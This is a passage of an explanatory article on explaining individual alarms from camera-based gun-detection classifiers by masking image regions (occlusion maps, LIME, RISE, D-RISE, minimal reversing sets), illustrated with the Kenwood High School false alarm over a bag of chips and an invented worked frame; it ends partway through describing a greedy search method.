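# Explaining a single alarm from a vision-based security system by masking image regions and finding similar past cases

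## What it means to explain an alarm

A vision-based security system connects cameras to software that searches the footage for particular objects or people and alerts staff when it finds a likely match. Schools use such systems to look for guns; shops and police forces use them to look for intruders or faces on a watchlist. Most use an image classifier, a neural network trained on many labelled pictures. Given a new image, the classifier produces a number for each class of object or person it can recognise. The number for the flagged class, such as "gun", is the *score*. The vendor or the customer sets a *threshold*, and the system raises an alarm whenever the score is at or above it.

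A classifier computes a score from millions of learned weights but gives no reasons for it, and an investigator cannot tell from the weights why one frame scored 0.90 and the next 0.30. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to explain a single decision without interpreting the weights. One is to change the image, run the same classifier again and check whether the alarm goes away. Another is to search past footage for images that the network represents in a similar way and look up how those cases turned out.

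### From camera frame to police response

The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, run one of the better documented systems. The school board approved a $2.66 million project that runs to May 2027, according to *Safer Schools* (2023), a post on Conduit Street, a blog about Maryland county government. The schools use Gun Detect, made by the Virginia company Omnilert. According to The Baltimore Banner, it searches frames from the schools' existing cameras for people and the objects around them. The district counts more than 7,000 cameras, while the state inspector general counts 9,500.

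When an object looks enough like a gun to reach the threshold, the alert goes to Omnilert's monitoring staff, according to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*, a Newsweek explainer. If they pass it on, the school district's safety staff validate or cancel it. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a validated alert leads to a call to the police, and a cancelled one leads to no further action. Other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

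Matthews reports the inspector general's finding that the monitoring stage filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification. If both rates apply to the same set of flagged objects, about 400 of every 10,000 would have reached the district and fewer than four would have required police notification. Some of the others were replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look, so not all of them were classifier errors. But an investigator who picks an alarm at random will almost certainly be explaining one that people decided not to act on.

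"Alarm" can refer to any of these stages. In the narrow sense, an alarm occurs when the classifier's score reaches the threshold, before anyone has looked at the frame. Rerunning the classifier can test only this sense.

### The counterfactual test

Write x for the image that the classifier received, f(x) for the score it returned, and t for the threshold. The system raised an alarm, so

f(x) ≥ t.

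A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to the input, which turns x into a new image x′. If

f(x′) < t,

then x′ is a *counterfactual*: a changed version of the input for which the system would have decided differently. The explanation lies in the difference between the two images.

Suppose a frame scores 0.90 and the alarm threshold is 0.60. An investigator covers the object in the person's hand with a patch of background, changes nothing else, and runs the classifier again. The covered pixels are the *mask*, and what replaces them is the *fill*. If the score drops to 0.35, the alarm depended on those pixels, because it would not have gone off with this patch in their place. If the score drops only to 0.72, the change affected the score but would not have stopped the alarm. It would have stopped the alarm if the threshold were 0.80. An investigator who does not know the threshold can therefore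 report how far the score moved, but not which changes would have reversed the decision.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this form of explanation for individual automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They had European data protection law in mind, and cases such as a refused loan: the applicant learns that the bank turned him down at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted him at £45,000. He can use that to understand the decision, to contest it, or to work out what he would have to change. He needs no account of the bank's model. To find such a statement automatically, they searched for the x′ that makes this quantity small:

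λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output, d measures the distance between the original input and the changed input x′, and λ sets how much weight the output gets. The squared term pushes the output towards y′, and the distance term keeps x′ close to the real case. For an alarm, y′ would be a score below t.

Requiring a counterfactual to be close to the original causes problems for images. An income is a single meaningful number, but a camera frame has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so the smallest numerical change that alters the score may be a faint speckle that nobody can see. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell discussed this link between counterfactuals and what machine-learning researchers call adversarial examples. The speckled image meets the definition of a counterfactual but is useless to a school principal. Masking avoids this problem by changing only whole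 regions that a person can name, such as the bag, the hand or the bench.

### Kenwood High School, October 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice, eating a bag of Doritos. The Omnilert system flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched him, and found the bag.

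Baltimore County Public Schools published this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: two district safety officials and a county police representative review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17 p.m.: the principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct because it is after hours.
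- 7:23 p.m.: the first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The police arrived about seventeen minutes after the cancellation. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reads as though the cancellation followed the search, but the district's timeline and the students' complaint both put it before the search.

Within days, an Omnilert spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the software had mistaken the bag for a gun because of peculiar lighting, the colouring on the bag and the way the student was holding it. He added that the image still looks like a gun to most people, even those who know it isn't one. The company would not release the image, citing its privacy policy. Police had shown it to the student, who told the paper that it looked like a bag of chips. He described his pose as "two hands and one finger out", according to Hindustan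 Times' *AI flagged Doritos bag as gun, police handcuff four Maryland teens*.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education gave a somewhat different cause in a November 2025 report. In passages quoted by The Baltimore Banner, the office wrote that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat" and attributed the alert to the student's hand movement, including its position and angle. He was holding an item near his hip or pocket, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers at a slight angle. Matthews also lists the object's reflective properties, which the other press accounts don't mention. (Newsweek discloses that it used an AI assistant on the story.) The inspector general also found that fifteen people had received the notification, including ten in the police department, and that zooming in on the picture on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation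 message. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police.

On 17 November 2026, four students sued defendants including Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the complaint alleges that the alert carried a 90 percent confidence rating, that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent a screenshot to the resource officer, and that the police dispatched officers at 7:21. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports the further claim that the responding officers had not seen the cancellation. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the suit says the principal "overrode" the cancellation, which is hard to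 reconcile with the inspector general's account that she missed the notice. No court had ruled on these allegations when the suit was reported. Omnilert told WMAR-2 that it was sorry for what the students went through, that it builds its system to send anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, and that it would respond in court.

### Image, training and response

People who ask why the Kenwood alarm happened may be asking about the image, the classifier's training, or what the staff and police did. The answers are easy to confuse, and the public statements about the case mix them.

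The question about the image is what in the frame x brought the score up to the threshold t, with t and the classifier f held fixed. Masking is a way to answer this because it changes only x.

A question about training concerns why f responds to such a frame the way it does. Perhaps the developers' training pictures contained many dark pistols at hip height and very few shiny packets in the same position. This is a guess about Kenwood, but one could test it by adding the missing pictures, training a new classifier f*, and checking whether f*(x) falls below t for the same x. Masking can't test it, because every masked image goes through the old f. An investigator could prove that the glint on a bag drove the score and still not know how the network came to treat glints that way.

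One can also explain the response to the alarm by holding the frame, the score and the alarm fixed and imagining changes to what people did or could see on their phones. For example, would the principal have called the resource officer if the cancellation message had stayed visible on the enlarged picture? Charles County, also in Maryland, offers a rough comparison. It sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team, whose director told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts". Under that arrangement, the Kenwood principal would have had no alert to pass on.

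The alarm was a cause of the search, since without it nobody would have had a picture to forward. But knowing which pixels triggered the alarm explains very little of why officers arrived after three reviewers had cleared the alert. Omnilert's statement to CBS that the system "operated as designed" doesn't identify those pixels. It refers to the system sending a possible threat to human review, which would have happened whichever part of the frame had produced the score.

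### Putting the stated causes to the test

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it describes what the classifier's output depended on. People's judgment that an image looks like a gun is weak evidence of what the output depended on. Omnilert's monitors thought the image resembled a gun, three official reviewers cancelled the alert within about two minutes, and the student saw a bag of chips. Even if they had all agreed, the network might have responded to something none of them noticed.

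Testing a stated cause would require rerunning the classifier on altered frames, and nobody appears to have published such a test. In its quoted statements, Omnilert names causes but doesn't mention testing them, and the press accounts of the inspector general's report don't describe any such rerun. Each stated cause can still be turned into a yes-or-no question, which for every row below is whether f(x′) falls below t.

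| Stated cause | Who gave it | Changed frame x′, with all else as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Omnilert | The same scene under even light |
| Colouring of the bag | Omnilert | The same bag in one plain colour |
| How he held the bag | Omnilert | The same bag, gripped by its top edge |
| Position and angle of the hand | Inspector general | The same hand and item, upright at chest height |
| Reflective properties of the object | Inspector general, in Newsweek's account | The same bag with its highlights dulled |
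| The student's race | His family | A different skin tone, with the same pose and object |

Several of these changes require careful image editing, because a clumsy edit could itself change the score. The answers would still distinguish between the two official accounts. If the bag's colouring mattered, as Omnilert says, a plain grey bag in the same grip might well have raised no alarm. If the hand's position and angle caused the alarm, the grey bag should have scored about as high as the blue one. Movement is harder to test because a single still doesn't show it. If the software scores frames one at a time, "hand movement" can only mean where the hand was in that frame. If it scores a run of frames, x has to be the whole run.

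Omnilert's list also doesn't specify how its three items combine. They might all have been necessary, so correcting any one of them would have stopped the alarm. Or the lighting and the grip might each have been enough on their own, so correcting only one would have changed nothing. In this second case, called *overdetermination*, someone who tested one cause at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

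The finding on bias has the same gap. The inspector general's office had received complaints that the detection algorithm targets students of colour and disadvantaged students more than others. WMAR-2 News reported that the office found no evidence of this, and The Baltimore Banner gives the reason that the software does not consider a person's race or gender and focuses solely on a moving object. This is a weak argument, because a classifier with no field for race still receives pixels that show the colour of the hand and its contrast with whatever the hand is holding. The network could depend on either even if nobody intended it to. The last row of the table would check this for the one frame. But the complaints were about rates, and checking those would require comparing how often the system falsely flags students of different groups across its thousands of alerts. Neither press account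 mentions such a comparison, so the finding as reported is based on a description of what the software is meant to analyze.

The student's grandfather, who rejects the finding, told WMAR-2 News that a white woman walking her dog on the school grounds would not have set off a false alarm and that a black person doing the same would have. Like the official claim, this counterfactual claim about f is untested, but someone with access to the classifier could test it. He also questioned, in the Banner, whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. Rerunning the classifier could not answer that question, because it concerns a person's decision after the alarm.

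Running any row of the table requires the original frame, the classifier version that scored it, and the threshold in force that evening. Omnilert declined to release the frame, and press accounts don't report the threshold. If the alleged 90 percent is the classifier's score, the threshold was no higher than 0.90.

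## Reproducing the alarm and masking one region at a time

Before masking anything, an investigator should run the classifier on the untouched frame and check that it returns the score in the system's log. If the log has 0.91 and the rerun gives 0.87, the frame, the software or the settings differ from the ones that raised the alarm, and masking tests would explain the rerun's score instead of the logged one. Differences in the third or fourth decimal place are usually harmless, since they can arise from processors rounding differently, but they matter if the score is right at the threshold.

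### What to preserve

Of the things needed to reproduce an alarm, the original frame is the easiest to lose. Cameras compress video as they record it, exporting a clip usually compresses it again, and taking a screenshot often resizes the image too. Each step changes pixel values slightly, and a network can respond to fine texture that people don't notice. The picture that staff share after an alarm may well be one of these altered copies. In the Kenwood case, the students allege that the principal forwarded a screenshot. The best version to keep is the decoded pixel array that the software passed to the classifier, saved in a lossless format. If a rerun on a screenshot scores below the threshold, the investigator learns very little about the original alarm.

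Vendors also update their models, and a newer version may score the same frame quite differently, so the investigator needs the version that was running at the time. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report this kind of explanation. The first item is to state the model, the input and the exact output number that the study explains. Later items cover the fill, how the masks were chosen, the number of samples and the random seeds. An investigator who can't fill in those items won't be able to repeat the tests a year later.

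The classifier rarely receives the frame at the size the camera recorded. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, subtracted an average value from each colour channel and divided by a fixed number, as is typical when testing image classifiers. That resizing would reduce an object 40 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame to less than five pixels. An investigator who skips the resizing, or uses a different routine for it, is testing a different input from the one that raised the alarm.

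Preprocessing also affects what a mask does. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that setting pixels to zero after preprocessing implicitly fills them with a particular colour. With the averages that Nishankar and colleagues used, that colour is a slightly warm grey, with red, green and blue values of about 124, 116 and 104 out of 255. Setting pixels to zero before preprocessing makes them black. Two investigators who both report that they "set the pixels to zero" could therefore have run different tests.

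The last thing to preserve is the full decision rule, which may include more than one threshold. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector that, in operation, applies a second, stricter confidence filter and waits for confirmation across several frames. To rerun an alarm from such a system, an investigator needs the neighbouring frames and the settings for both steps, because a test on one frame can only explain why that frame passed.

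### Which number to track

The last step in a classifier usually turns a raw number for each class, called a logit, into a probability between 0 and 1. This conversion squeezes a wide range of raw numbers into the last hundredth below 1. A score near 1 can therefore hardly move even when a mask removes much of what supported it. Converting the score p to *log-odds* undoes the squeezing:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

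If a mask lowers a score from 0.999 to 0.99, the drop of 0.009 would be invisible on most heat maps. But the odds fall from 999:1 to 99:1, and the log-odds from 6.91 to 4.60. The same 2.31 drop in log-odds would lower a score of 0.55 to 0.11.

A small change ΔL in the log-odds changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)ΔL. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.001 at a score of 0.999, so the same change in log-odds changes the probability about 250 times less at 0.999 than at 0.5.

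Using log-odds (L) instead of the score (p) doesn't change which masks cancel the alarm or the order of single masks on one frame, because L rises whenever p does. A threshold of 0.80 is the same as log-odds of 1.39. Log-odds do change the apparent size of each drop, which matters when comparing frames that started from different scores. They can also change the order when a method averages over many masks. For example, scores of 0.999 and 0.50 have a lower average (0.75) than two scores of 0.80, but in log-odds the first pair averages 3.45 and the second 1.39.

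Rounding causes trouble at the top of the scale too. A log entry of 0.99 could stand for anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which is 4.18 to 5.29 in log-odds. It's worth asking the vendor for the unrounded number or the logits.

When a classifier chooses among several classes, their probabilities usually sum to 1, so masking a region can lower the probability of "gun" either by reducing the support for "gun" or by increasing the support for "phone". An investigator can tell these cases apart by recording the logits for all classes.

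### Sliding a grey square across the frame

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier located the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The resulting *occlusion map* showed where covering the picture lowered that probability most.

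In one of their pictures, covering a dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the most probable label became "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball. In another, the strongest feature in one of the network's internal layers responded to lettering on a car, while the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. So even measurements from inside a network can point to a different region from the one that most affects its output.

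Write x_u for the frame with the square at position u. The map's value at u is then

D(u) = f(x) − f(x_u),

or the same difference in log-odds. A positive value means that covering the spot lowered the score. A negative value means that covering it raised the score, as might happen if the square hid something that made the object look less like a gun.

A window w pixels wide, moved s pixels at a time across a square image W pixels wide, has (W − w)/s + 1 positions along each side. Moving a 64-pixel window 32 pixels at a time over a 640-pixel image gives 576/32 + 1 = 19 positions per side, or 361 runs of the classifier. Reducing the step to 8 pixels gives 73 positions per side and 5,329 runs.

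The smaller step makes the map finer but doesn't solve the problem of window size. A 64-pixel window covers only 1 percent of a 640-pixel image. If the suspicious object is 150 pixels long, more than half of it stays visible at every position, and the map may show almost no effect even though the score depends entirely on the object. A window large enough to cover the object may also cover the hand, so the map can't separate their effects. It helps to run the test at several window sizes, and to draw the regions by hand once the investigator suspects particular parts of the image.

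An occlusion map is simple to interpret because each value comes from one altered frame that anyone can look at and run again. The map applies only to those frames. Abhishek and Kamath (2022) note in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* that results from perturbation methods are specific to the exact parts of the input that were changed and how they were changed. For example, a drop in the score when a grey square covers part of the frame is evidence only about the effect of a grey square in that place.

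### LIME: segments and a fitted linear model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME uses *superpixels*, which are connected patches of similar pixels, instead of a square window. A sleeve might be one superpixel and a strip of fence another.

LIME greys out a random selection of superpixels, runs the classifier on the result, and repeats this many times. It records each altered frame as a list z of ones and zeros, with 1 for each superpixel that stayed visible and 0 for each one under grey. It then fits a linear model to the scores:

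g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

The weight w₁ estimates how much the first superpixel adds to the score when it is visible. LIME chooses the weights to make this sum, taken over all the altered frames, as small as possible:

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's score for the altered frame. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives more influence to altered frames that resemble the original, where D is the distance between the altered frame and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. LIME keeps only a few superpixels, up to ten in the paper's image examples, so that the explanation stays short.

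Each altered frame requires one run of the model. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Inception, then a large image classifier, took around ten minutes.

LIME's weights depend on the assumption that each superpixel adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever else is visible. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the original image, there may be no faithful linear explanation. One such case is overdetermination, where either of two regions would keep the score high on its own. The linear model can only give each region part of the credit, so a reader can't tell from the weights that either would have been enough. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled scores and showing users the result. A poor fit is a reason to disregard an alarm's weights.

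The segmentation also limits what LIME can find, because LIME can't weight a dark phone and a dark jacket separately if they merge into one superpixel. The random sampling is another problem. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. An easy check is to run LIME again with different random seeds and a different segmentation. If the top superpixel changes, the first result depended partly on arbitrary settings.

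### RISE: an average over random masks

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, needs neither superpixels nor a linear model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid random parts of an image thousands of times and asked which pixels tended to be visible when the score was high. For a pixel λ, the estimate is

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ),

where N is the number of random patterns, x ⊙ Mᵢ is the frame after multiplying each pixel by the corresponding value in the i-th pattern, and Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if the pixel stays visible and 0 if it turns black. E[M] is the average value of the patterns, which corrects for how often a pixel is visible.

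*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes S(λ) more simply, ignoring the blurred edges of the patterns, as the mean score over the altered frames in which the pixel is visible. If a pixel is visible in three frames that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its value is 0.6.

Hiding each pixel independently would add fine noise to the image, which can sharply change a classifier's output. RISE therefore starts from a coarse grid, 7 by 7 cells in the original experiments, and switches each cell on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which softens the edges, and then shifts it by a random number of pixels. In a frame 640 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid would be about 91 pixels wide, so a small object and the hand holding it would often be hidden together.

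Using more patterns makes the map less noisy. With 4,000 patterns, each pixel stays visible in about 2,000. If the scores of those frames have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their mean is roughly 0.3/√2,000, or 0.007. Halving that error takes four times as many patterns. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 patterns for one network and 8,000 for another, and still found background noise in some maps. For medical images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that users of RISE report the number, size and stride of their masks, and investigators of alarms have the same reasons to report them.

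Petsiuk and colleagues reported that RISE beat both LIME and the sliding window in tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The tests removed or restored pixels in order of importance. Part of RISE's advantage may have come from running the model more times. RISE used 4,000 or 8,000 runs, while LIME used 1,000 samples. The sliding window needs 441 runs when a 64-pixel window moves 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image.

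RISE values shouldn't be compared with the alarm threshold. RISE darkens about half of the frame in every run, so a value of 0.6 is an average over badly damaged pictures. Even a pixel with no influence receives the average score of all the altered frames, so only the differences between pixel values indicate which pixels matter. To find out whether a bright area on a RISE map could have reversed the alarm, the investigator has to mask that area in the original frame and run the classifier again.

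### D-RISE: random masks for detectors that draw boxes

Many gun-detection systems use an *object detector* rather than a classifier. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box class scores. When part of the frame is hidden, the boxes may move, merge or vanish, so it isn't obvious which score to follow. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues adapted RISE to this case in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) and named the result D-RISE.

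For each altered frame, D-RISE compares the original detection d with every new candidate detection d′ and computes

s(d, d′) = IoU × class similarity × objectness.

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the new box is to contain an object of any kind, and D-RISE leaves it out for detectors that don't produce it. The highest s among the new candidates replaces the score in the RISE sum.

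Suppose the original gun box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the closest box after masking is the same size but 20 pixels to the right. The boxes overlap by 4,800 square pixels and together cover 7,200, so the IoU is 0.67. If the original detection gives gun a probability of 1, and the new box has probabilities of 0.6 for gun, 0.3 for phone and 0.1 for umbrella, the class similarity is 0.88. With an objectness of 0.70, the product is 0.41. Because D-RISE multiplies the three terms, a low value for any one of them lowers the result.

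D-RISE therefore measures how far the original detection survives, but the alarm can continue even if that detection is lost. If a system raises an alarm for any gun box in the frame, the relevant score f(x) is the highest gun score of any box. A mask might eliminate the box around a student's hand while a new gun box appears on a nearby railing. D-RISE would record a large effect, but the alarm would still go off. D-RISE also compares the original detection with the detector's many rough candidates, most of which detectors normally discard before reporting their results. If a vendor's interface returns only the final boxes, a weakened detection may disappear, and the investigator can't tell a slight weakening from a total loss.

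Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on errors with a planted cause. They trained YOLOv3, an object detector, on pictures in which every box containing a fire hydrant had a blue dot at its top left corner. They moved the dot elsewhere in test pictures. In one, the detector reported a fire hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. This is close to what an investigator of a false alarm needs, because the experimenters knew the right answer in advance, but it is an illustrative example rather than a measured success rate.

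In ordinary pictures, their maps often highlighted areas outside the box, such as ski poles for skis and the tap for a sink. A map of a gun alarm could likewise highlight the arm or the posture instead of the object. An investigator who masks only the inside of the box would miss this.

With 5,000 random patterns on a 16 by 16 grid, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, a slower detector, on an Nvidia V100 graphics card. The same runs can be used to explain every detection in the image. At the same speed per run, the 361 positions of the sliding window would take about 5 seconds for YOLOv3 and 12 seconds for Faster R-CNN, so any of these methods needs little computing time for a single alarm.

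### What researchers use now

Occlusion dates from 2013, LIME from 2016 and RISE from 2018, and all three remain in use. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes LIME, RISE and SHAP as foundational tools for explaining image classifiers. SHAP averages a region's effect over many combinations of the other regions. *XAI-CLIP* (2026) applies occlusion, LIME and RISE to medical images. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE, with 4,000 patterns on an 8 by 8 grid, as a neutral comparison for methods that depend on a network's internal structure.

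These methods have lasted partly because they need only the classifier's inputs and outputs, which may be all an outside investigator has. *TriggerNet* (2025) recommends RISE for detectors available only through an online interface or as compiled software. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes counterfactual methods as particularly suited to black-box models. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that LIME and RISE mainly explain a detection's class, while D-RISE also explains the position of its box.

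The most useful recent comparison is the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, who tested 13 explanation methods on eight image classifiers and a fixed set of 1,000 pictures. The classifiers included an older convolutional network, which analyses an image starting from small neighbourhoods, and several transformers, most of which let distant parts of an image interact more directly. One of the benchmark's measures, Max-Sensitivity, records how much an explanation map changes when the picture changes slightly, so lower values mean steadier maps.

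| Method | Max-Sensitivity across the eight classifiers |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.19 to 0.44 |
| Occlusion | 0.71 to 1.45 |
| LIME | 1.27 to 3.18 |

On every classifier, LIME's maps changed more than RISE's when the picture was slightly altered. This matters when only a recompressed frame survives, since recompression also alters the picture slightly. The figures come from three altered copies of each picture and one random seed, so they are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the exact differences between them.

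A steady map can still be a poor one. In the same benchmark, the attention rollout method had the lowest Max-Sensitivity, 0.09, on the one classifier where it could run. But the brightest point of its maps fell inside the rectangle around the object only 64 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent for a random point.

For each classifier, Nishankar and colleagues also ranked the methods by how often their brightest point fell on the object. The average correlation between those rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean the order was always the same. A method's good record on one kind of network is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another. An investigator who doesn't know what kind of network the vendor uses has even more reason to run two methods and compare them.

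### An invented frame

In this invented example, a gun detector gives a frame a score of 0.91, above the alarm threshold of 0.80. The investigator outlines the held object (A), the hand (B) and a patch of glare on a fence (C), and treats everything else as one region (D). She fills one region at a time with flat grey, leaves the others untouched and reruns the detector.

| Region under grey | Score | Drop in score | Log-odds | Drop in log-odds | Alarm |
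|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | – | 2.31 | – | On |
| A, held object | 0.84 | 0.07 | 1.66 | 0.66 | On |
| B, hand | 0.86 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.50 | On |
| C, glare on fence | 0.90 | 0.01 | 2.20 | 0.12 | On |
| D, everything else | 0.91 | 0.00 | 2.31 | 0.00 | On |

With the held object greyed out, the score is still 0.84 and the alarm still goes off. Cancelling the alarm would take a drop of more than 0.11, or 0.93 in log-odds, and masking any single region lowers the score by less than that. Masking the object produces about 70 percent of the required drop in log-odds. At a threshold of 0.85, it would have cancelled the alarm. A heat map of these drops would show the object brightest, then the hand, then a faint patch on the fence. Someone looking at it would probably conclude that the detector mistook the object for a gun, which may be right, and that this caused the alarm, which the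 masking results don't support at the current threshold.

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) criticizes methods such as LIME and RISE for usually reducing their results to one importance score per region. Ranking regions by these scores can help an investigator choose where to start, but it doesn't identify a change that would have reversed the system's decision.

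Masking the object may have lowered the score only slightly because the hand or the glare was enough to keep it high. The grey patch also preserves the object's outline, so the detector may be responding to a gun-like shape in someone's hand, and a different fill could give a different score. In D, which masked everything except the object, the hand and the glare, the score was still 0.91, so the alarm didn't need the rest of the scene.

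The drops for the object and the hand add up to 0.12, just more than the 0.11 needed, but adding them assumes that the object contributes the same amount whether or not the hand is visible. The only way to check this is to grey out both and run the detector again.

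## Finding the smallest set of regions that reverses the alarm

The investigator now greys out pairs of regions in the invented frame. She then covers everything except the held object and, in a separate test, everything except the hand.

| Regions under grey | Still visible | Score | Drop in log-odds | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C, D | 0.35 | 2.93 | Off |
| A and C | B, D | 0.82 | 0.80 | On |
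| B and C | A, D | 0.85 | 0.58 | On |
| B, C and D | A, held object | 0.83 | 0.73 | On |
| A, C and D | B, hand | 0.81 | 0.86 | On |

The alarm stops only when grey masks cover both the object and the hand. Masking each one separately lowers the log-odds by amounts that add up to about 1.15, and a drop of that size would put the score at 0.76. Masking both together lowers the log-odds by 2.93. For the two pairs that include the glare, the separate drops add up to 0.77 and 0.61, close to the drops of 0.80 and 0.58 measured when each pair is masked together.

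The last two rows explain the difference. The score is 0.83 with the object alone and 0.81 with the hand alone, both above the threshold of 0.80, so the alarm stayed on when she masked only one of them. Ranking regions by how much the score drops when each is masked separately puts the object first, but this frame would probably still raise an alarm if the vendor retrained the detector to ignore such objects and changed nothing else.

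Removing the highest-ranked segments fairly often fails to change the classifier's answer. In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) took 100 pictures of cats and found, for each one, a set of segments whose removal changed the answer. They then removed the same number of segments, choosing those ranked highest by LIME or SHAP. The answer changed in 49 percent of cases for LIME and 62 percent for SHAP. The comparison favors their own method, which keeps searching until the answer changes.

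### Reversing sets and sufficient sets

Write x∖R for the frame with every region in R under grey. R is a *reversing set* if

f(x∖R) < t,

and it is *minimal* if no smaller part of R does the same. A *sufficient set* S keeps the alarm on when grey covers everything outside S. The object and the hand form a minimal reversing set, since neither cancels the alarm alone. Each is also a sufficient set with only one member, so the alarm is overdetermined.

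"Minimal" is a weaker claim than "smallest". A set of five regions is minimal if restoring any part of it brings the alarm back, even if masking a different set of two regions also cancels the alarm. In the invented frame, no smaller set than the object and the hand cancels the alarm, because the investigator masked each of the four regions alone and the alarm remained each time.

She has not tried covering D, the rest of the scene, together with just one of A, B or C. She could skip those runs if the detector were *monotonic*, meaning that uncovering more of the original frame never switches the alarm off. The alarm stayed on with A, C and D covered, so in a monotonic detector it would also stay on with only A and D covered. Every reversing set in a monotonic detector must include at least one region from every sufficient set, because a sufficient set left fully visible would keep the alarm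 on. Since the object and the hand are each sufficient, every reversing set would have to contain both.

Image classifiers aren't reliably monotonic. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small patch of a photograph that a standard network classified as "ladybug", the same label it gave the whole photograph. Uncovering a few more pixels (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

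Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) report a more reassuring figure in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. For each of several area sizes, they searched for the most helpful pixels to leave visible. In 98.45 percent of ImageNet validation images, a larger area never gave a lower score, up to the area that restored the original score. But they chose the best pixels they could find for each area, while an investigator covers regions for other reasons and may uncover unhelpful ones. It is therefore better to run the three missing pairs than to assume monotonicity.

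### Trying every combination, smallest first

The investigator can find a smallest set by masking every region alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and stopping at the first size where a set cancels the alarm. That set is guaranteed to be a smallest one because every smaller set has already failed. The guarantee holds only for the regions she drew, the fill she used and the threshold in force. Size is measured in regions rather than pixels, so region D, which covers most of the frame, counts the same as the hand.

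The time needed depends on the largest set of segments the search has to test. Fifty segments have 1,225 pairs, 19,600 sets of three and 230,300 sets of four. D-RISE's timing for YOLOv3 works out to about 14 milliseconds per run. At that speed, testing all the pairs would take 17 seconds, and testing every set of up to four segments would take just under an hour. Testing all the subsets, about 10¹⁵, would take half a million years.

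An hour of computing is acceptable for a single alarm. The exhaustive search becomes impractical when the smallest set is large, when the investigator has hundreds of alarms to explain, or when the vendor limits how often she can query the classifier. The other methods need fewer runs but aren't guaranteed to find the smallest set.

### Greedy search

Vermeire and Martens' method, SEDC (Search for EviDence Counterfactual), extends the most promising set one segment at a time:

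1. Mask each segment alone. If any of them changes the decision, stop.
2. Otherwise, take the set that has lowered the score most so far, and mask it together with each remaining segment in turn.
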